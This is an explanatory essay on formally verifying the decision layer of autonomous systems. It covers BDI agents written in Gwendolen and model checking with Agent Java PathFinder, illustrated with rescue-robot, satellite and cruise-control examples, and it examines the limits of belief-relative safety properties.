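# Verifying the decisions of autonomous systems through a separate symbolic agent

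## What is a decision-making agent, and what does it mean to verify one?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses what to do, and does it, without a person directing each step. Spacecraft, unmanned aircraft, driverless cars and household robots can all be autonomous to some degree. Dennis and Fisher, in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the boundary with a legged robot that walks in a straight line over changing ground. A robot that takes shorter steps on ice and lifts its legs higher on sand is adapting through continuous feedback, and they would not yet call it autonomous. They would if it could also leave the line to look at something. They admit that the boundary is often hard to draw.

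In some autonomous systems, a small, separate program makes all the choices such as whether to turn off the line. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues, many of them computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, built tools to verify such programs. Verifying a program means proving mathematically that every choice it can make meets a stated requirement.

### Three layers

*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a three-layer structure that many autonomous systems share. The bottom layer is hardware, such as sensors, motors and propulsion. The middle layer is continuous control, the software that keeps adjusting quantities such as thrust and heading. The top layer is the decision layer, which makes discrete choices, such as which of several destinations to travel to.

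Human crews already divide the work of flying an aircraft this way. An autopilot can hold a path, keep the aircraft level and steer around obstacles. Fisher and Dennis point out in *Verifiable Autonomy* that the pilot still decides where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. In an unmanned aircraft of this design, a program makes these decisions. Once the program has chosen a destination, the autopilot flies there, and the program steps in again only if the destination changes, a fault appears or something unexpected happens.

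The decision layer rarely handles raw measurements. A control system may store a vehicle's position as real numbers, while the decision layer only needs to know whether the vehicle is close enough to where it should be. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) use a component they call an abstraction engine to translate the measurements into discrete information. Each discrete item that reaches the decision layer from outside, such as "thruster x is broken", is a percept. A percept of this kind is either present or absent, so a computer can try both cases, which it couldn't do for every value of a real number.

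Fisher and colleagues therefore propose a different kind of analysis for each layer. Engineers test the hardware in real environments, analyse the control software mathematically and test it in simulation, and formally verify the decisions.

### Rational agents and how to read one

In computer science, an agent is any component that makes its own decisions. A neural network that steers a car would qualify, even if no one could explain why it steered left. Fisher and colleagues therefore use a narrower term, "rational agent", for a program that has explicit reasons for its choices, so that an engineer can inspect those reasons.

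A decision-making agent is usually described with the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. These terms are technical and imply nothing about minds. Beliefs are entries in a store of facts, and goals are entries in a separate store. An agent "believes that the road is clear" when its store of facts contains or implies that fact.

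Most of the verified agents in this line of work run in Gwendolen, a BDI language that Dennis and Farwer, in *Gwendolen*, presented in 2008 and designed with verification in mind. A Gwendolen programmer mainly writes initial beliefs and plans. Fisher and colleagues illustrate plans with a hungry agent that has money and no food. In Gwendolen's notation, with the goals renamed as states to reach, their example becomes:

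```
+!eaten [achieve] : {B has_money, ~B has_food} <-
      +!at_shop [achieve],
      buy_food,
      +!at_home [achieve],
      eat,
      +eaten;
```

Everything before the colon is the trigger, the event that makes the plan relevant. The symbols `+!` mark the arrival of a new goal, here the goal of having eaten. A new belief can also be a trigger. For example, a rescue robot might have a plan that starts when it comes to believe there is rubble in front of it.

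The braces hold the guard, the condition under which the plan applies. `B` stands for "believes" and `~` for "not", so the agent must believe that it has money and must not believe that it has food. The second condition also holds if the agent has no belief either way about whether it has food.

The body, a list of steps, follows the arrow. The first step sets a new goal, being at the shop, which requires another plan. `buy_food` is an action because it has no symbol in front of it, and another part of the system carries it out. The next two steps are the goal of being home and the action of eating. The last line adds a belief, as shown by the plus sign without an exclamation mark.

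The interpreter drops a goal labelled `achieve` only when it finds a matching belief, and otherwise looks for a plan again (Dennis, 2024, *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*). It drops a goal labelled `perform` after one attempt, successful or not. The last line of the eating plan adds the matching belief itself, so if the action `eat` failed without warning, the agent would still believe that it had eaten. A more careful programmer would delete that line and wait for a percept to confirm the meal.

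Gwendolen's interpreter works through such plans in a fixed cycle. It selects an intention, finds the plans that fit it, picks one, executes the next step, and then collects new percepts and messages.

### Writing down a requirement

To verify an agent, an engineer first needs a requirement precise enough for a computer to check. Temporal logic expresses the parts of the requirement that concern time. Its formulas describe a run of the program, which is the sequence of states it passes through. Dennis and colleagues combine temporal logic with operators that refer to the agent's internal state.

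| Operator | Plain reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| □ p | always: p holds now and at every later moment | □ ¬B bad: the agent never believes that something bad is the case |
| ◇ p | eventually: p holds now or at some later moment | ◇ B eaten: sooner or later the agent believes that it has eaten |
| B p | the agent believes p | B has_money |
| G p | the agent has the goal of making p true | G eaten |
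| I p | the agent intends p: it has the goal and has selected a plan for it | I eaten |
| A p | the agent's latest action was p | A buy_food |

The operator ◇ ("eventually") sets no deadline, so a satellite that corrects its orbit after a century satisfies it, as does one that takes a minute.

Dennis and colleagues combine the operators in a formula for a rescue robot, B found_human → ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free). It means that if the robot believes it has found a trapped human, then eventually it either believes the human is free or intends to free them. The formula refers only to the robot's beliefs and intentions, not to the human's actual situation. Requirements like this are called belief-relative properties because they concern what the agent does given what it believes, whether or not the belief is true.

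### Testing, simulation and proof

Dennis and Fisher distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the system meets the real need. A system can be proved to meet its specification and still fail validation if the specification states the wrong requirement.

Engineers often verify programs by testing them. One test is enough for Dennis's example, a program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10, because it has only one possible run. An agent program has many possible runs because several agents may act in different orders and each may receive different percepts and messages at every step. A test covers only one of these runs. Testing on real equipment gives the best available evidence about that equipment, including faults that no one thought to model, but it leaves the other runs unchecked. Simulation lets an engineer try thousands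 of runs, including ones too dangerous to stage. These are still only a sample, and how informative each one is depends on how accurately the simulation represents the real world.

A proof covers every run of what the engineer has formally described, but only that. For example, if the description omits icy roads, the proof doesn't cover driving on them.

### Model checking with four states

Model checking can produce such a proof automatically. The checker explores every state a system can reach and looks for a violation of the required property. If it finds one, it returns the violating run, called a counterexample.

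The shopping plan is small enough to check by hand. Take the requirement □(A buy_food → B has_money): whenever the agent buys food, it believes at that moment that it has money. Begin just after the plan has started, and end at the till. Two things can vary, whether the agent has reached the shop and whether it believes that it has money, which gives four states:

1. walking, with the belief that it has money (the starting state, since the guard has just passed);
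2. walking, without that belief;
3. buying, with the belief;
4. buying, without it.

Suppose percepts can arrive in any combination. The agent can then move from state 1 or 2 to any of the four states, while states 3 and 4 are final. The walk can last any number of steps, so there are infinitely many possible runs, but only four states and eight transitions. The checker tries state 3 and finds nothing wrong. It backtracks, tries state 4 and finds a violation, with the counterexample "start walking, lose the money, buy anyway". The guard was true when the agent chose the plan, and nothing made the agent check it again at the till. Tests in which the agent always kept its money would have missed the fault.

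The repair replaces the action `buy_food` with a goal whose plan has the guard `B has_money`. This makes state 4 unreachable, and a second check proves the requirement for walks of every length.

A different requirement, ◇ A buy_food, fails even after the repair. In the counterexample, the agent walks for ever and the percept `at_shop` never arrives. This may be a false alarm, because real shops are a finite distance away. The four-state system allows such a run because it is an over-approximation, a simplified model that allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. A property that holds in every behaviour of the model therefore also holds in the real system, but a violation may come from a behaviour that only the model allows.

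Dennis illustrates the same trade-off with a cruise-control agent that accelerates until it receives the percept `at_speed_limit`. If each step of acceleration in the model adds one unit of speed and the percept arrives at five units, there is only one possible run. Checking the model is then equivalent to running the program once, and doesn't cover a car with a faulty speed sensor. Dennis instead supplies percepts at random, regardless of what the car does. "If the car accelerates, it will eventually be at the speed limit" is then false, as it would be for a car with a dead engine. To recover useful results, the engineer adds environmental assumptions, which are explicit statements about the world that the proof depends on.

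One can also build an assumption into the model, for instance by withholding `at_speed_limit` until the car has accelerated. This leaves fewer states to explore, but Dennis warns that it raises the risk of excluding behaviour that occurs in the real environment, such as a car gathering speed downhill. If the model does exclude such behaviour, it is no longer an over-approximation, and properties proved with it are no longer guaranteed to hold in the real environment.

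### Checking the program itself

In ordinary model checking, an engineer builds an abstract model of the program, such as the four states above, and the result applies to that model, which may contain mistakes. Program model checking removes the modelling step by exploring the executions of the actual code. Java PathFinder, a NASA tool, does this for Java with a modified virtual machine (the software that executes Java programs) that can return to an earlier point in a run and take the other branch. Gwendolen's interpreter runs on Java, so Dennis, Fisher and colleagues could extend the tool into Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which checks agent programs against formulas with the operators in the table above.

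Program checking is slow. A sample run in Dennis's manual checks that one of two cooperating rescue robots never comes to believe `bad`. AJPF explored 2,055 states in 14 seconds, executing about 117 million Java instructions. Program checking also still requires a model of the agent's environment. The checker runs the agent's own code, but a piece of Java has to stand in for the motorway, the orbit or the collapsed building.

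### Where the idea came from

The layered design comes from robotics. Rodney Brooks described a layered control system for a mobile robot in 1986, though it had no symbolic decision-maker on top. By 1997, Gat and co-authors were writing about three-layer architectures. BDI goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 book on intentions and plans. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned it into a design for software agents in the first half of the 1990s, and in 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak, the ancestor of Gwendolen and most other BDI languages.

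Verification followed once tools could check programs directly. Willem Visser and colleagues published their method for Java in 2003, and in 2006 Visser, Fisher, Rafael Bordini and Michael Wooldridge applied model checking to multi-agent programs. In *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues called their system the first comprehensive approach to verifying programs in BDI languages. The claim depends on the word "comprehensive", because the 2006 work had already verified agent programs. The 2011 system added a layer between the checker and the agent language so that one tool could check programs in several languages.

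## Why separate high-level decisions from perception and control?

An engineer could build an autonomous system as one large program that senses, steers and chooses, and then try to verify all of it together. Fisher, Dennis and their colleagues argue for taking the choices out and verifying them alone. They don't number their premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. Every important choice passes through one component, the rational agent.
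2. The agent's choices depend on a finite number of discrete inputs.
3. A model checker can therefore examine every choice the agent could make.
4. Engineers can assure the control software and the hardware by mathematical analysis and testing.
5. The property that matters most is that the system never knowingly chooses a bad option.

If all five claims were true, we could establish most of what we need to know before trusting the system with ordinary engineering and a proof about one small program. Some of the claims are better supported than others.

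### Which choices reach the agent

Whether the agent makes every important choice depends on how the designer divides decisions between it and the control system. In *Verifiable Autonomy*, the slides of a 2015 talk, Fisher gives the agent goal selection, prediction and cooperation, and leaves path following, quick reactions and obstacle avoidance to the control system. That seems reasonable for an aircraft at altitude. On a city street, though, the choice between braking behind a cyclist and overtaking her may be the most important one a car makes all day. If the designer treats it as obstacle avoidance and leaves it to the control system, a proof about the agent doesn't cover it.

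It is also unclear how many real systems have a separate decision-maker. Muehlhauser asked Fisher about this in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Fisher had only anecdotal evidence. Engineers in universities and in the aerospace and automotive industries had given him the impression that separate "executive" modules were becoming more common, but he wasn't sure that robotics was moving the same way. Separation is best treated as a requirement that the designer has to meet for each system.

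### Finite, but not small

The case for discrete inputs is stronger because the agent works from percepts rather than raw measurements. According to *Verifying autonomous systems*, the agent relies on the control software to alert it when a value crosses a threshold. For example, a satellite's control system may register a fuel pressure of 65.3, while the agent learns only whether the thruster is broken.

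Someone still has to choose the threshold, and that decision lies outside the agent. If an engineer sets the alarm pressure too low, the agent will keep using a leaking thruster, even though every proof about its choices remains valid.

The agent's memory also has to be finite, because Dennis and colleagues assume that a run passes through only finitely many different states. An agent that kept a running count of its messages could break that assumption even if it received only one kind of input.

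Even a finite number of cases can be too many to check. Ten independent yes-or-no percepts have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million, and the checker has to go through them again each time the percepts can change. Dennis and colleagues report that one check of a single satellite agent took well over an hour, and that they had to restrict which percepts could arrive in most of their satellite experiments. The search in those experiments is exhaustive only over the inputs that the engineer kept. They list those inputs with each result, so readers can see what the proof doesn't cover.

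### What the argument leaves to other engineers

For control and hardware, the argument relies on other people's methods. This is reasonable for a conventional feedback controller, which measures a system's state and corrects it, because equations describe the controller's behaviour and engineers have long experience of analysing them.

The control layer in *Verifying autonomous systems* includes neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that search for solutions by a process modelled on natural selection). The article calls systems controlled by these methods opaque and very hard to analyse. Moving a neural network below the decision layer stops it from making the high-level choices but doesn't make it easier to analyse. If the network supplies the agent's percepts, its mistakes become the agent's false beliefs.

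In the summary of their article, Fisher, Dennis and Webster distinguish checking that a system chooses correctly given its beliefs from checking that those beliefs are accurate. They address only the first.

### From "nothing bad happens" to "the agent never believes something bad"

Safety verification traditionally aims to prove that nothing bad ever happens (□¬bad). Proving this for a car requires a description of the car, the roads, the weather and other drivers, and no such description is exact. Dennis and colleagues add that the assumptions in a detailed model lie deep in executable code, where users and even the modellers may fail to notice them. The researchers therefore replace the requirement with one about the agent's beliefs, which a checker can test by looking in the agent's store of facts.

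Their 2013 preprint gives the new requirement as □ B ¬bad and explains it in words as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". These aren't equivalent. Read literally, the formula means that at every moment the agent believes that nothing bad is happening. The explanation in words corresponds to □ ¬B bad, with the "not" on the other side of the belief operator. Dennis and colleagues kept both the formula and the explanation in the journal version. For an agent whose beliefs are consistent, there are three cases at any moment:

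| What the agent believes | B ¬bad (the formula) | ¬B bad (the wording) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing bad is happening | true | true |
| No belief either way | **false** | **true** |
| Something bad is happening | false | false |

The middle row matters a lot in practice. If a car's cameras fail, no percepts reach the agent. If only a percept can make the agent believe `collision_ahead`, it never acquires that belief, so it satisfies the requirement as worded at any speed and in any traffic. An agent whose programmer forgot to connect the percept satisfies it too. The less the agent knows, the easier the requirement is to satisfy. Logicians call a requirement "vacuously" true when it holds only because the situation it concerns never arises.

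The literal formula doesn't have this weakness, because the blind car has no belief that the road ahead is clear and so fails it. But both versions also count noticing a problem as a violation. If "bad" means that a satellite has left its path, and a leaking fuel line pushes it off course, the agent violates both requirements as soon as it recognises what has happened. An agent that never noticed would still satisfy the worded version. For the satellite, Fisher, Dennis and Webster verified a more sensible requirement: once the agent believes it is off the path, it eventually intends to return.

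AJPF, the agent model checker, limits the choice further because the belief operator in its property language applies only to simple facts. An engineer can write ¬B bad but not B ¬bad. The nearest substitute is to require the agent to believe a separate fact, such as `safe`. Gwendolen doesn't add that belief automatically when the agent can't derive `bad` from what it has stored. The interpreter only treats `bad` as not believed.

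A better requirement ties an action to a positive belief. For a cruise-control agent, Dennis and colleagues proved □(A accelerate → B safe), which means that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. A blind agent can satisfy this only by never accelerating, so it at least fails cautiously.

Even a positive belief can come from missing information. The rescue robot in the same paper concludes that an area is empty if it believes every square on its map is empty. Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found a human or that the area is empty. If the map were blank, the robot would have no squares to check, so it would immediately conclude that the area is empty and leave without searching. This would still satisfy the requirement. The map in their example had squares on it, so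 the mistake couldn't happen there, but checking the requirement would not have caught it.

Requirements that something good eventually happens have a similar problem. ◇good becomes ◇B good, which only requires the agent to eventually believe that the good thing has happened. The hungry agent therefore satisfies ◇B eaten if it records that it has eaten after the action `eat` has failed.

### Accidental and deliberate harm

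Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend the weaker requirement on moral as well as practical grounds. They distinguish an "innocent" robot, which causes danger because its beliefs were inaccurate, from one that knew about the danger and went ahead. They write that few safeguards can protect anyone from a "vindictive" robot, so they want above all to rule out deliberate danger.

*Verifying autonomous systems* expresses the idea in a formula:

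B(φ → ◇bad) → □¬I φ

The formula means that if the agent believes achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends φ. AJPF can't check the formula as it stands, because the belief inside it is a statement about the future, not a simple fact. The formula is also too strict, because it forbids an agent that once held the belief from ever intending φ again, even after learning that the belief was mistaken. It is trivially true for an agent with no beliefs about consequences.

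This last point probably affects many of the verified programs. Their beliefs mostly concern the present, such as whether a thruster is broken or whether it is safe to change lane. The programmer, not the agent, knows that changing lane at the wrong moment causes crashes, and expresses this in the guard of a plan. So "never knowingly chooses a bad option" usually means that the agent never takes a certain action without a certain belief. A "deliberate" violation is then a programming error, like the shopping agent that buys food after it has stopped believing that it has money. Talk of a vindictive robot makes these errors sound more sinister than they are, but they do occur, and model checking is good at finding them.

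Suppose the rescue robot's sensors miss a survivor under the rubble and the robot leaves. On the article's account, the system isn't incorrect, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had. Separating the decision from perception doesn't help the survivor, but an engineer investigating the failure learns that the sensors, not the plans, need work.

There are also emergencies in which the agent believes every available option is bad, and a flat ban on choosing bad options gives no guidance there. As future work, the article proposes requiring that the agent never choose a course of action it believes is more likely to end badly than the alternatives. It adds that the requirement should account for how serious each outcome would be.

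Dennis and her co-authors seem to have become a little less sure that intent comes first. Their preprint says "the most crucial aspect" of verifying complex decision-making is that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. The journal version calls this only one of the most crucial aspects. Fisher (2019), in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, named at least two aspects of trustworthiness: whether a robot works reliably and predictably, and whether it is trying to help people and not harm them. Verifying the agent's choices mainly addresses the second. The journal version's more modest position is easier to defend, because a well-intentioned robot is still dangerous if it often fails to see people.

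### Is the agent like a pilot?

The main argument for judging an agent by its intentions is a comparison with people. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that we regard someone's behaviour as safe if they take account of all the information available to them and competently make the safest decision they can. Similarly, aircraft certifiers in effect take the pilot's benevolence for granted. They usually assume that a pilot with appropriate information and capabilities will act to keep the aircraft safe, and they rarely analyse this further.

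An engineer can read an agent's plans and prove that the agent tries to follow its safety requirements in every case the checker explores, which no one can do with a human pilot.

But the assumption about pilots includes the condition that they have "appropriate information and capabilities", and aviation authorities check this. They require medical examinations that include eyesight, and in a flight test the examiner watches whether the candidate keeps a lookout, monitors the instruments and notices when something fails. A candidate with excellent judgement who kept missing other aircraft wouldn't get a licence, whereas a belief-relative proof covers only the system's judgement.

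Dennis and colleagues want to know whether an agent would make the same decisions as a human operator who had the same sensor information. But human operators often have more information. A pilot who distrusts an instrument can check another one or look out of the window, whereas the agent will question a percept only if a programmer has written a plan for doing so. The comparison with human operators is a good reason to verify an agent's choices, but not a reason to skip testing what it perceives.

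### The rival: verify decisions and motion together

Engineers could verify mixed systems using hybrid automata before anyone model-checked the agents in them. A hybrid automaton describes a system as a set of states in which physical quantities keep changing. A heated room with a thermostat, for example, has two states, "heating" and "off". In each state, an equation (the flow condition) describes how the temperature changes, and a temperature limit (the invariant) determines how long the system may stay there. When the thermostat switches, a jump condition sets the starting values for the next state. The checker starts with a range of possible temperatures, calculates every temperature the room could reach before the switch, and carries the resulting range into the next state.

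Dennis and colleagues list four drawbacks of this method for systems that make complicated decisions:

- **It is hard to divide up.** The range of values in one state depends on the values carried over from the state before, so the checker must often treat the system as a single unit. This also makes it harder to reuse results after a change.
- **Only limited kinds of automaton have a checking procedure that is guaranteed to give an answer.** The most common kind, the linear hybrid automaton, allows only conditions made of linear inequalities joined by "and". A decision with more complex logic has to become a sequence of steps.
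- **The tools scale badly with the number of discrete states.** Those extra steps add states, and the checker may split each one further, into a separate case for every range of values with which the system can enter it.
- **The automaton is a model and not the program.** It describes the physical world along with the software, so a programmer generally can't use it as the control program.

PHAVer, a model checker for linear hybrid automata, can analyse a physical system together with a simplified model of its controller, or the controller together with a simplified model of the physical system. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to their own approach. KeYmaera, a theorem prover developed by Platzer, works on hybrid programs, which combine ordinary programming steps with differential equations and allow much richer logical conditions. Its proofs take time and need expert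 users, and complicated decisions are awkward to write in its low-level language. Engineers therefore often leave out the decision-making and build a model that allows every possible outcome. This produces false alarms about dangers that the real decision-maker would have avoided.

In return, hybrid methods can prove □¬bad itself, at least for the physics in the model. Loos and colleagues used KeYmaera to prove that cars which follow a particular distance rule don't collide, for any number of cars and lanes. AJPF couldn't have proved this theorem about the cars' positions and speeds, because it has no equations of motion and the cruise-control agent only receives a percept indicating whether the distance is safe. AJPF also checks particular cases, such as a search area of three by three squares, whereas a theorem prover can cover every size at once.

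Dennis and colleagues say their method complements hybrid verification, since each approach simplifies what the other examines closely. Fisher told Muehlhauser that the agent work adds detail about the discrete steps within a hybrid system. For a car that must brake in time, a proof about its motion is more useful than a check of the agent's decisions. Checking the agent adds most where many goals, faults and messages can interact, as in a satellite that has to repair itself while taking orders.

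### Keeping the agent small

Muehlhauser also suggested that a program with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a graph of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but asked whether that would still be true with 100,000 of each. Fisher replied that high-level rules stay relatively transparent as their number increases, but that verifying a very large agent is likely to be infeasible because the proof methods don't scale as well. The aim is therefore to keep the agent as small as possible. Fisher hoped that a logical language could replace 100,000 nodes with 1,000 rules, or even 100, but gave no example of such a reduction.

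An agent can also be small because other components make more of the choices, and the proof then does not cover those choices. Fisher explained that separate, lower-level modules do the planning. The agent calls them and chooses between the plans they return.

Suppose a delivery robot's planner returns three routes, labelled only with their lengths, and all three cross a school playground at break time. The agent picks the shortest. Every proof about its decisions still holds, but none of its options avoid the playground, because the planner left out a fourth route along the road. A label such as `crosses_playground` would let the agent reject all three routes, but only if an engineer had thought of the label in advance and the planner applied it correctly.

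Putting every important choice in the agent makes it harder to check the agent exhaustively. As the agent shrinks, the proof gets easier but covers less. At the extreme, an agent whose only plan is to do whatever the planner recommends would be trivial to verify, but the proof would be almost useless. Fisher gave no rule for how small to make the agent.

Fisher did mention that some roboticists ease the conflict by adding a "monitor" or "governor", which assesses the safety or ethics of each proposed action before the robot takes it. He regards this as another agent making high-level decisions, here about which actions to permit. It doesn't have to produce plans, so it can stay small and still block actions proposed by much larger components. With the right label, a governor could have blocked all three playground routes. The robot would then have stayed where it was, because a governor can't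 supply the missing fourth route.

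## How can decisions be checked without a model of the world?

During a check, something has to stand in for the sensors, controllers and other agents that the agent's code reacts to. Dennis and colleagues don't try to simulate them. They feed the agent every combination of inputs that could reach it, whether or not the combination makes physical sense. Their method has four main steps:

1. List every percept and message that can reach the agent.
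2. Replace everything outside the agent with a small program that supplies these inputs at random.
3. Have AJPF follow every outcome of the random choices and check the required property on every run.
4. State assumptions about the sensors, the motors or the surroundings, and use logic to derive a stronger conclusion from what AJPF has proved.

If an engineer later learns something new about the sensors, only the fourth step changes. If the agent's program changes, the checking starts again.

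### Listing the inputs

The abstraction engine makes the first step much easier. In the satellite and cruise-control systems, the engine and the agent share a set of beliefs, and sensor data reaches the agent only after the engine has turned it into a shared belief. An engineer can therefore search the engine's code for the places where it adds a shared belief (marked `+Σ`) or removes one (`-Σ`). This line comes from the cruise-control engine:

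```
+speed(S) : {B speed_limit(Y), ~B at_speed_limit, Y < S} <- +Σ(at_speed_limit);
```

When the engine receives a speed reading S above the limit Y, it adds the shared belief `at_speed_limit`. The rest of the code produces three more inputs: `safe`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`.

In the same line, the engine adds the belief only when the car exceeds the limit, not when it reaches it. The agent keeps accelerating, as long as that is safe, until it has the belief, so the car will go slightly too fast. AJPF can't detect this because the method keeps the name of the input and discards the rule that produces it.

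Some inputs have parameters whose values aren't in the code. For the percept `broken(X)`, Dennis and colleagues took the names of the three thrusters from the satellite's hardware. Another percept contains a route plan's name, and the control software generates that name as it runs. The agent passes the name on without examining it, so one placeholder could stand for every possible name.

Messages come from other agents, so the engineer reads those agents' programs and notes every instruction that sends one. This covers only known agents whose messages arrive intact. Dennis and colleagues explicitly leave out corrupted messages and malicious senders. They compiled their lists by hand and hoped to automate the work so that nobody would overlook an input. Automation would be worthwhile because AJPF doesn't warn about a missing input and completes a proof that covers less than the engineer thinks.

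### Supplying the inputs at random

The verification environment is a Java program that replaces the outside world. It adds and removes shared beliefs and messages, but does not model orbits, roads or motion. Each time the agent acts, the environment picks a new set of inputs at random.

*Verifying autonomous systems* explains that AJPF treats a random choice, which has only one outcome in an ordinary run, as a branch. It explores both the run in which the percept arrives and the run in which it doesn't. Every action can therefore succeed or fail, since the percept that would confirm it may or may not arrive. The branching ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-million sensor failure gets its own branch, just as a normal reading does.

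AJPF also has to check runs that never end. Fisher and Dennis explain the technique with a program that picks a number x from 1 to 4 and moves it one step at a time towards 2. The requirement is ◇(x = 2). The checker negates this to get □(x ≠ 2) and builds a small automaton that accepts only runs in which x is never 2. The automaton advances together with the program and rejects each possible run (2; 1, 2; 3, 2; and 4, 3, 2) when x becomes 2, so no run violates the requirement.

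A finite search can cover infinite runs by detecting loops. If a faulty version of the program could switch back and forth between 3 and 4, the checker would soon return to a combination of program state and watcher state that it had already visited. The program could repeat that loop for ever, so the loop is a counterexample.

### What the operators test

At each state, the watcher must check whether statements such as "the agent believes it has found someone" are true. Dennis and colleagues define exactly when such statements are true. In the table, *ag* is the agent's current state, *ag*<sub>G</sub> is its store of goals, and f is a simple fact with no variables.

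| Formula | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| B f | *ag* ⊨ f | f follows from what the agent has stored, by the agent language's own rules of inference |
| G f | f ∈ *ag*<sub>G</sub> | f is in the agent's store of goals |
| I f | f ∈ *ag*<sub>G</sub>, with an intended means | f is in the store of goals, and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it |
| A f | the last action was f, by *ag* | the last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent took it |
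| P f | f holds in the environment | f is a percept that is currently true in the (simulated) environment |

An agent can believe facts that it has never stored. The rescue robot, for example, has no entry for `area_empty`, but B `area_empty` becomes true as soon as the robot can derive `area_empty` from its map. However, the agent has a goal f only if f itself is in the store.

Under the action operator, A f stays true until another action replaces f. A formula that pairs an action with a belief therefore also applies to the moments just after the action, when the belief may already have changed.

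### Finding a person on a grid

Dennis and colleagues based their rescue robot on RoboCup Rescue, a standard test scenario in which robots search collapsed buildings. Their version has a three-by-three grid with a person in one square. The robot can detect the person only from the same square. It picks an unchecked square and moves there. If it sees nobody, it marks the square as empty and picks another. The only percept that matters is seeing a person, which the verification environment supplies or withholds at random.

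AJPF proved this property:

(□ ¬B human) → (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2))

If the robot never believes that it sees a person, then for each of the nine squares it eventually believes that it is in that square. The formula has to list all nine squares because AJPF's property language has no way to write "for every square".

The main text of the paper misplaces the first bracket in the nine-square formula, putting □ in front of the whole implication, which would make the formula false. A robot that saw nobody in its first square and found the person in its second would violate this version, because it would never visit the other seven. The paper's appendix places the bracket correctly, as above.

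So far the result concerns only the robot's beliefs. To reach a conclusion about the actual person, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

- **Correct sensors:** at every moment, the robot believes that it sees a person if and only if the two are in the same square.
- **Correct movement:** at every moment and for every square, the robot believes that it is in the square if and only if it is.
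- **A stationary person:** there is one square in which the person is at every moment.

The conclusion is that the robot eventually finds the person, meaning that at some moment they are in the same square and the robot believes it sees the person.

Suppose the person is in square (2,1). Either the robot believes at some moment that it sees a person, or it never does. If it does, then by the sensor assumption the robot and the person are in the same square, so the robot has found the person.

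If the robot never believes that it sees a person, AJPF's result applies, and the robot eventually believes that it is in (2,1). By the movement assumption, it really is there. The person has never moved, so they are there too. By the sensor assumption, the robot then believes that it sees a person, which contradicts the premise, so this case can't occur. The same argument works for the other eight squares.

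Dennis and colleagues also used an automatic prover, the Logics Workbench, to derive the conclusion. Its input contains 28 yes-or-no statements: nine for where the person is, nine for where the robot is, nine for where the robot believes it is, and one for whether the robot believes it sees a person.

### What happens if the person moves

Suppose the person starts in (1,0). The robot checks (0,0), marks it as empty and goes on to (0,1). The person then steps into (0,0). The robot visits the remaining squares, including (1,0), finds nobody and concludes that the area is empty. Its sensors and motors worked correctly, and AJPF's result still holds because the robot visited every square.

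The proof fails at the step "the person is there too". The robot and the person were both in (1,0), but at different times. The robot's record that (0,0) is empty was true when the robot made it, but the program never removes it. Searching the grid a second time wouldn't fix the proof, since the person could move again.

The assumption about movement is also stronger than it looks. Each plan that moves the robot adds the belief that it is in the new square before carrying out the action `move_to`, so the belief is false at first even if the motors work perfectly. Strictly, the theorem applies only to a robot that arrives at the instant it updates its beliefs.

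A weaker assumption would be enough, namely that whenever the robot comes to believe it is in a square, it gets there and has time to look before that belief changes. Engineers could test this on a real robot, whereas the original assumption fails for any robot that takes time to move.

### Proving that something eventually happens

AJPF could prove, without assuming anything about the robot's motors, that the robot covers the grid, because the robot records its own location. If it waited for a percept to confirm each arrival, the property would fail, as the shopping agent's did when the `at_shop` percept never came.

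Most liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, fail when the environment can supply any inputs, because in some runs the inputs the agent needs never arrive. A single run in which the good outcome never happens is enough to violate the property. A safety property such as □ ¬B bad, by contrast, fails only if some run reaches a bad state.

What can be proved depends on how the agent forms its beliefs. Dennis and colleagues consider two versions of a second robot, which lifts rubble off the person. The first concludes that the person is free because it has moved some rubble. For this version, they could prove that a message from the searcher eventually leads the robot to believe the person is free. The second is more careful and keeps working until its sensors report that the rubble is clear. They could not prove that this version ever believes the person is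 free, but they could prove that once it believes there is a person at some position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes that they are free.

To get the stronger result back, they add an assumption:

□(I free(human) → ◇B clear)

If we assume that whenever the lifter intends to free the person, it eventually believes that the rubble is clear, then a message from the searcher does eventually lead to the belief that the person is free. The careless program doesn't need this assumption, so comparing the two programs only by how much AJPF can prove without assumptions would make the worse robot look better.

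The same reasoning works for the pair. If the searcher believes that it has found someone, it eventually sends a message. If the lifter receives the message, it eventually believes that the person is free. The two results connect under the assumption that every message sent eventually arrives. Dennis and colleagues could therefore check each robot alone, without exploring every combination of the two robots' inputs.

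An engineer can add an assumption after the check, as in the proof about the grid, or include it in the formula that AJPF checks, so that runs that break the assumption don't count as violations. Including it in the formula makes the automaton that AJPF builds from it larger. In the satellite work, adding conditions for two more thrusters made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time.

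### How quickly the cases multiply

If an agent has k yes-or-no percepts and each can change at every step, there are 2<sup>k</sup> possible inputs per step and 2<sup>kn</sup> possible input histories over n steps. The table applies this to three of the agents that Dennis and colleagues checked.

| Agent | Percepts (k) | Inputs per step | Histories over 5 steps | Histories over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
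| Searching robot | 1 | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Cruise control, one lane | 4 | 16 | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion |
| Cruise control, changing lanes | 7 | 128 | about 34 billion | about 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

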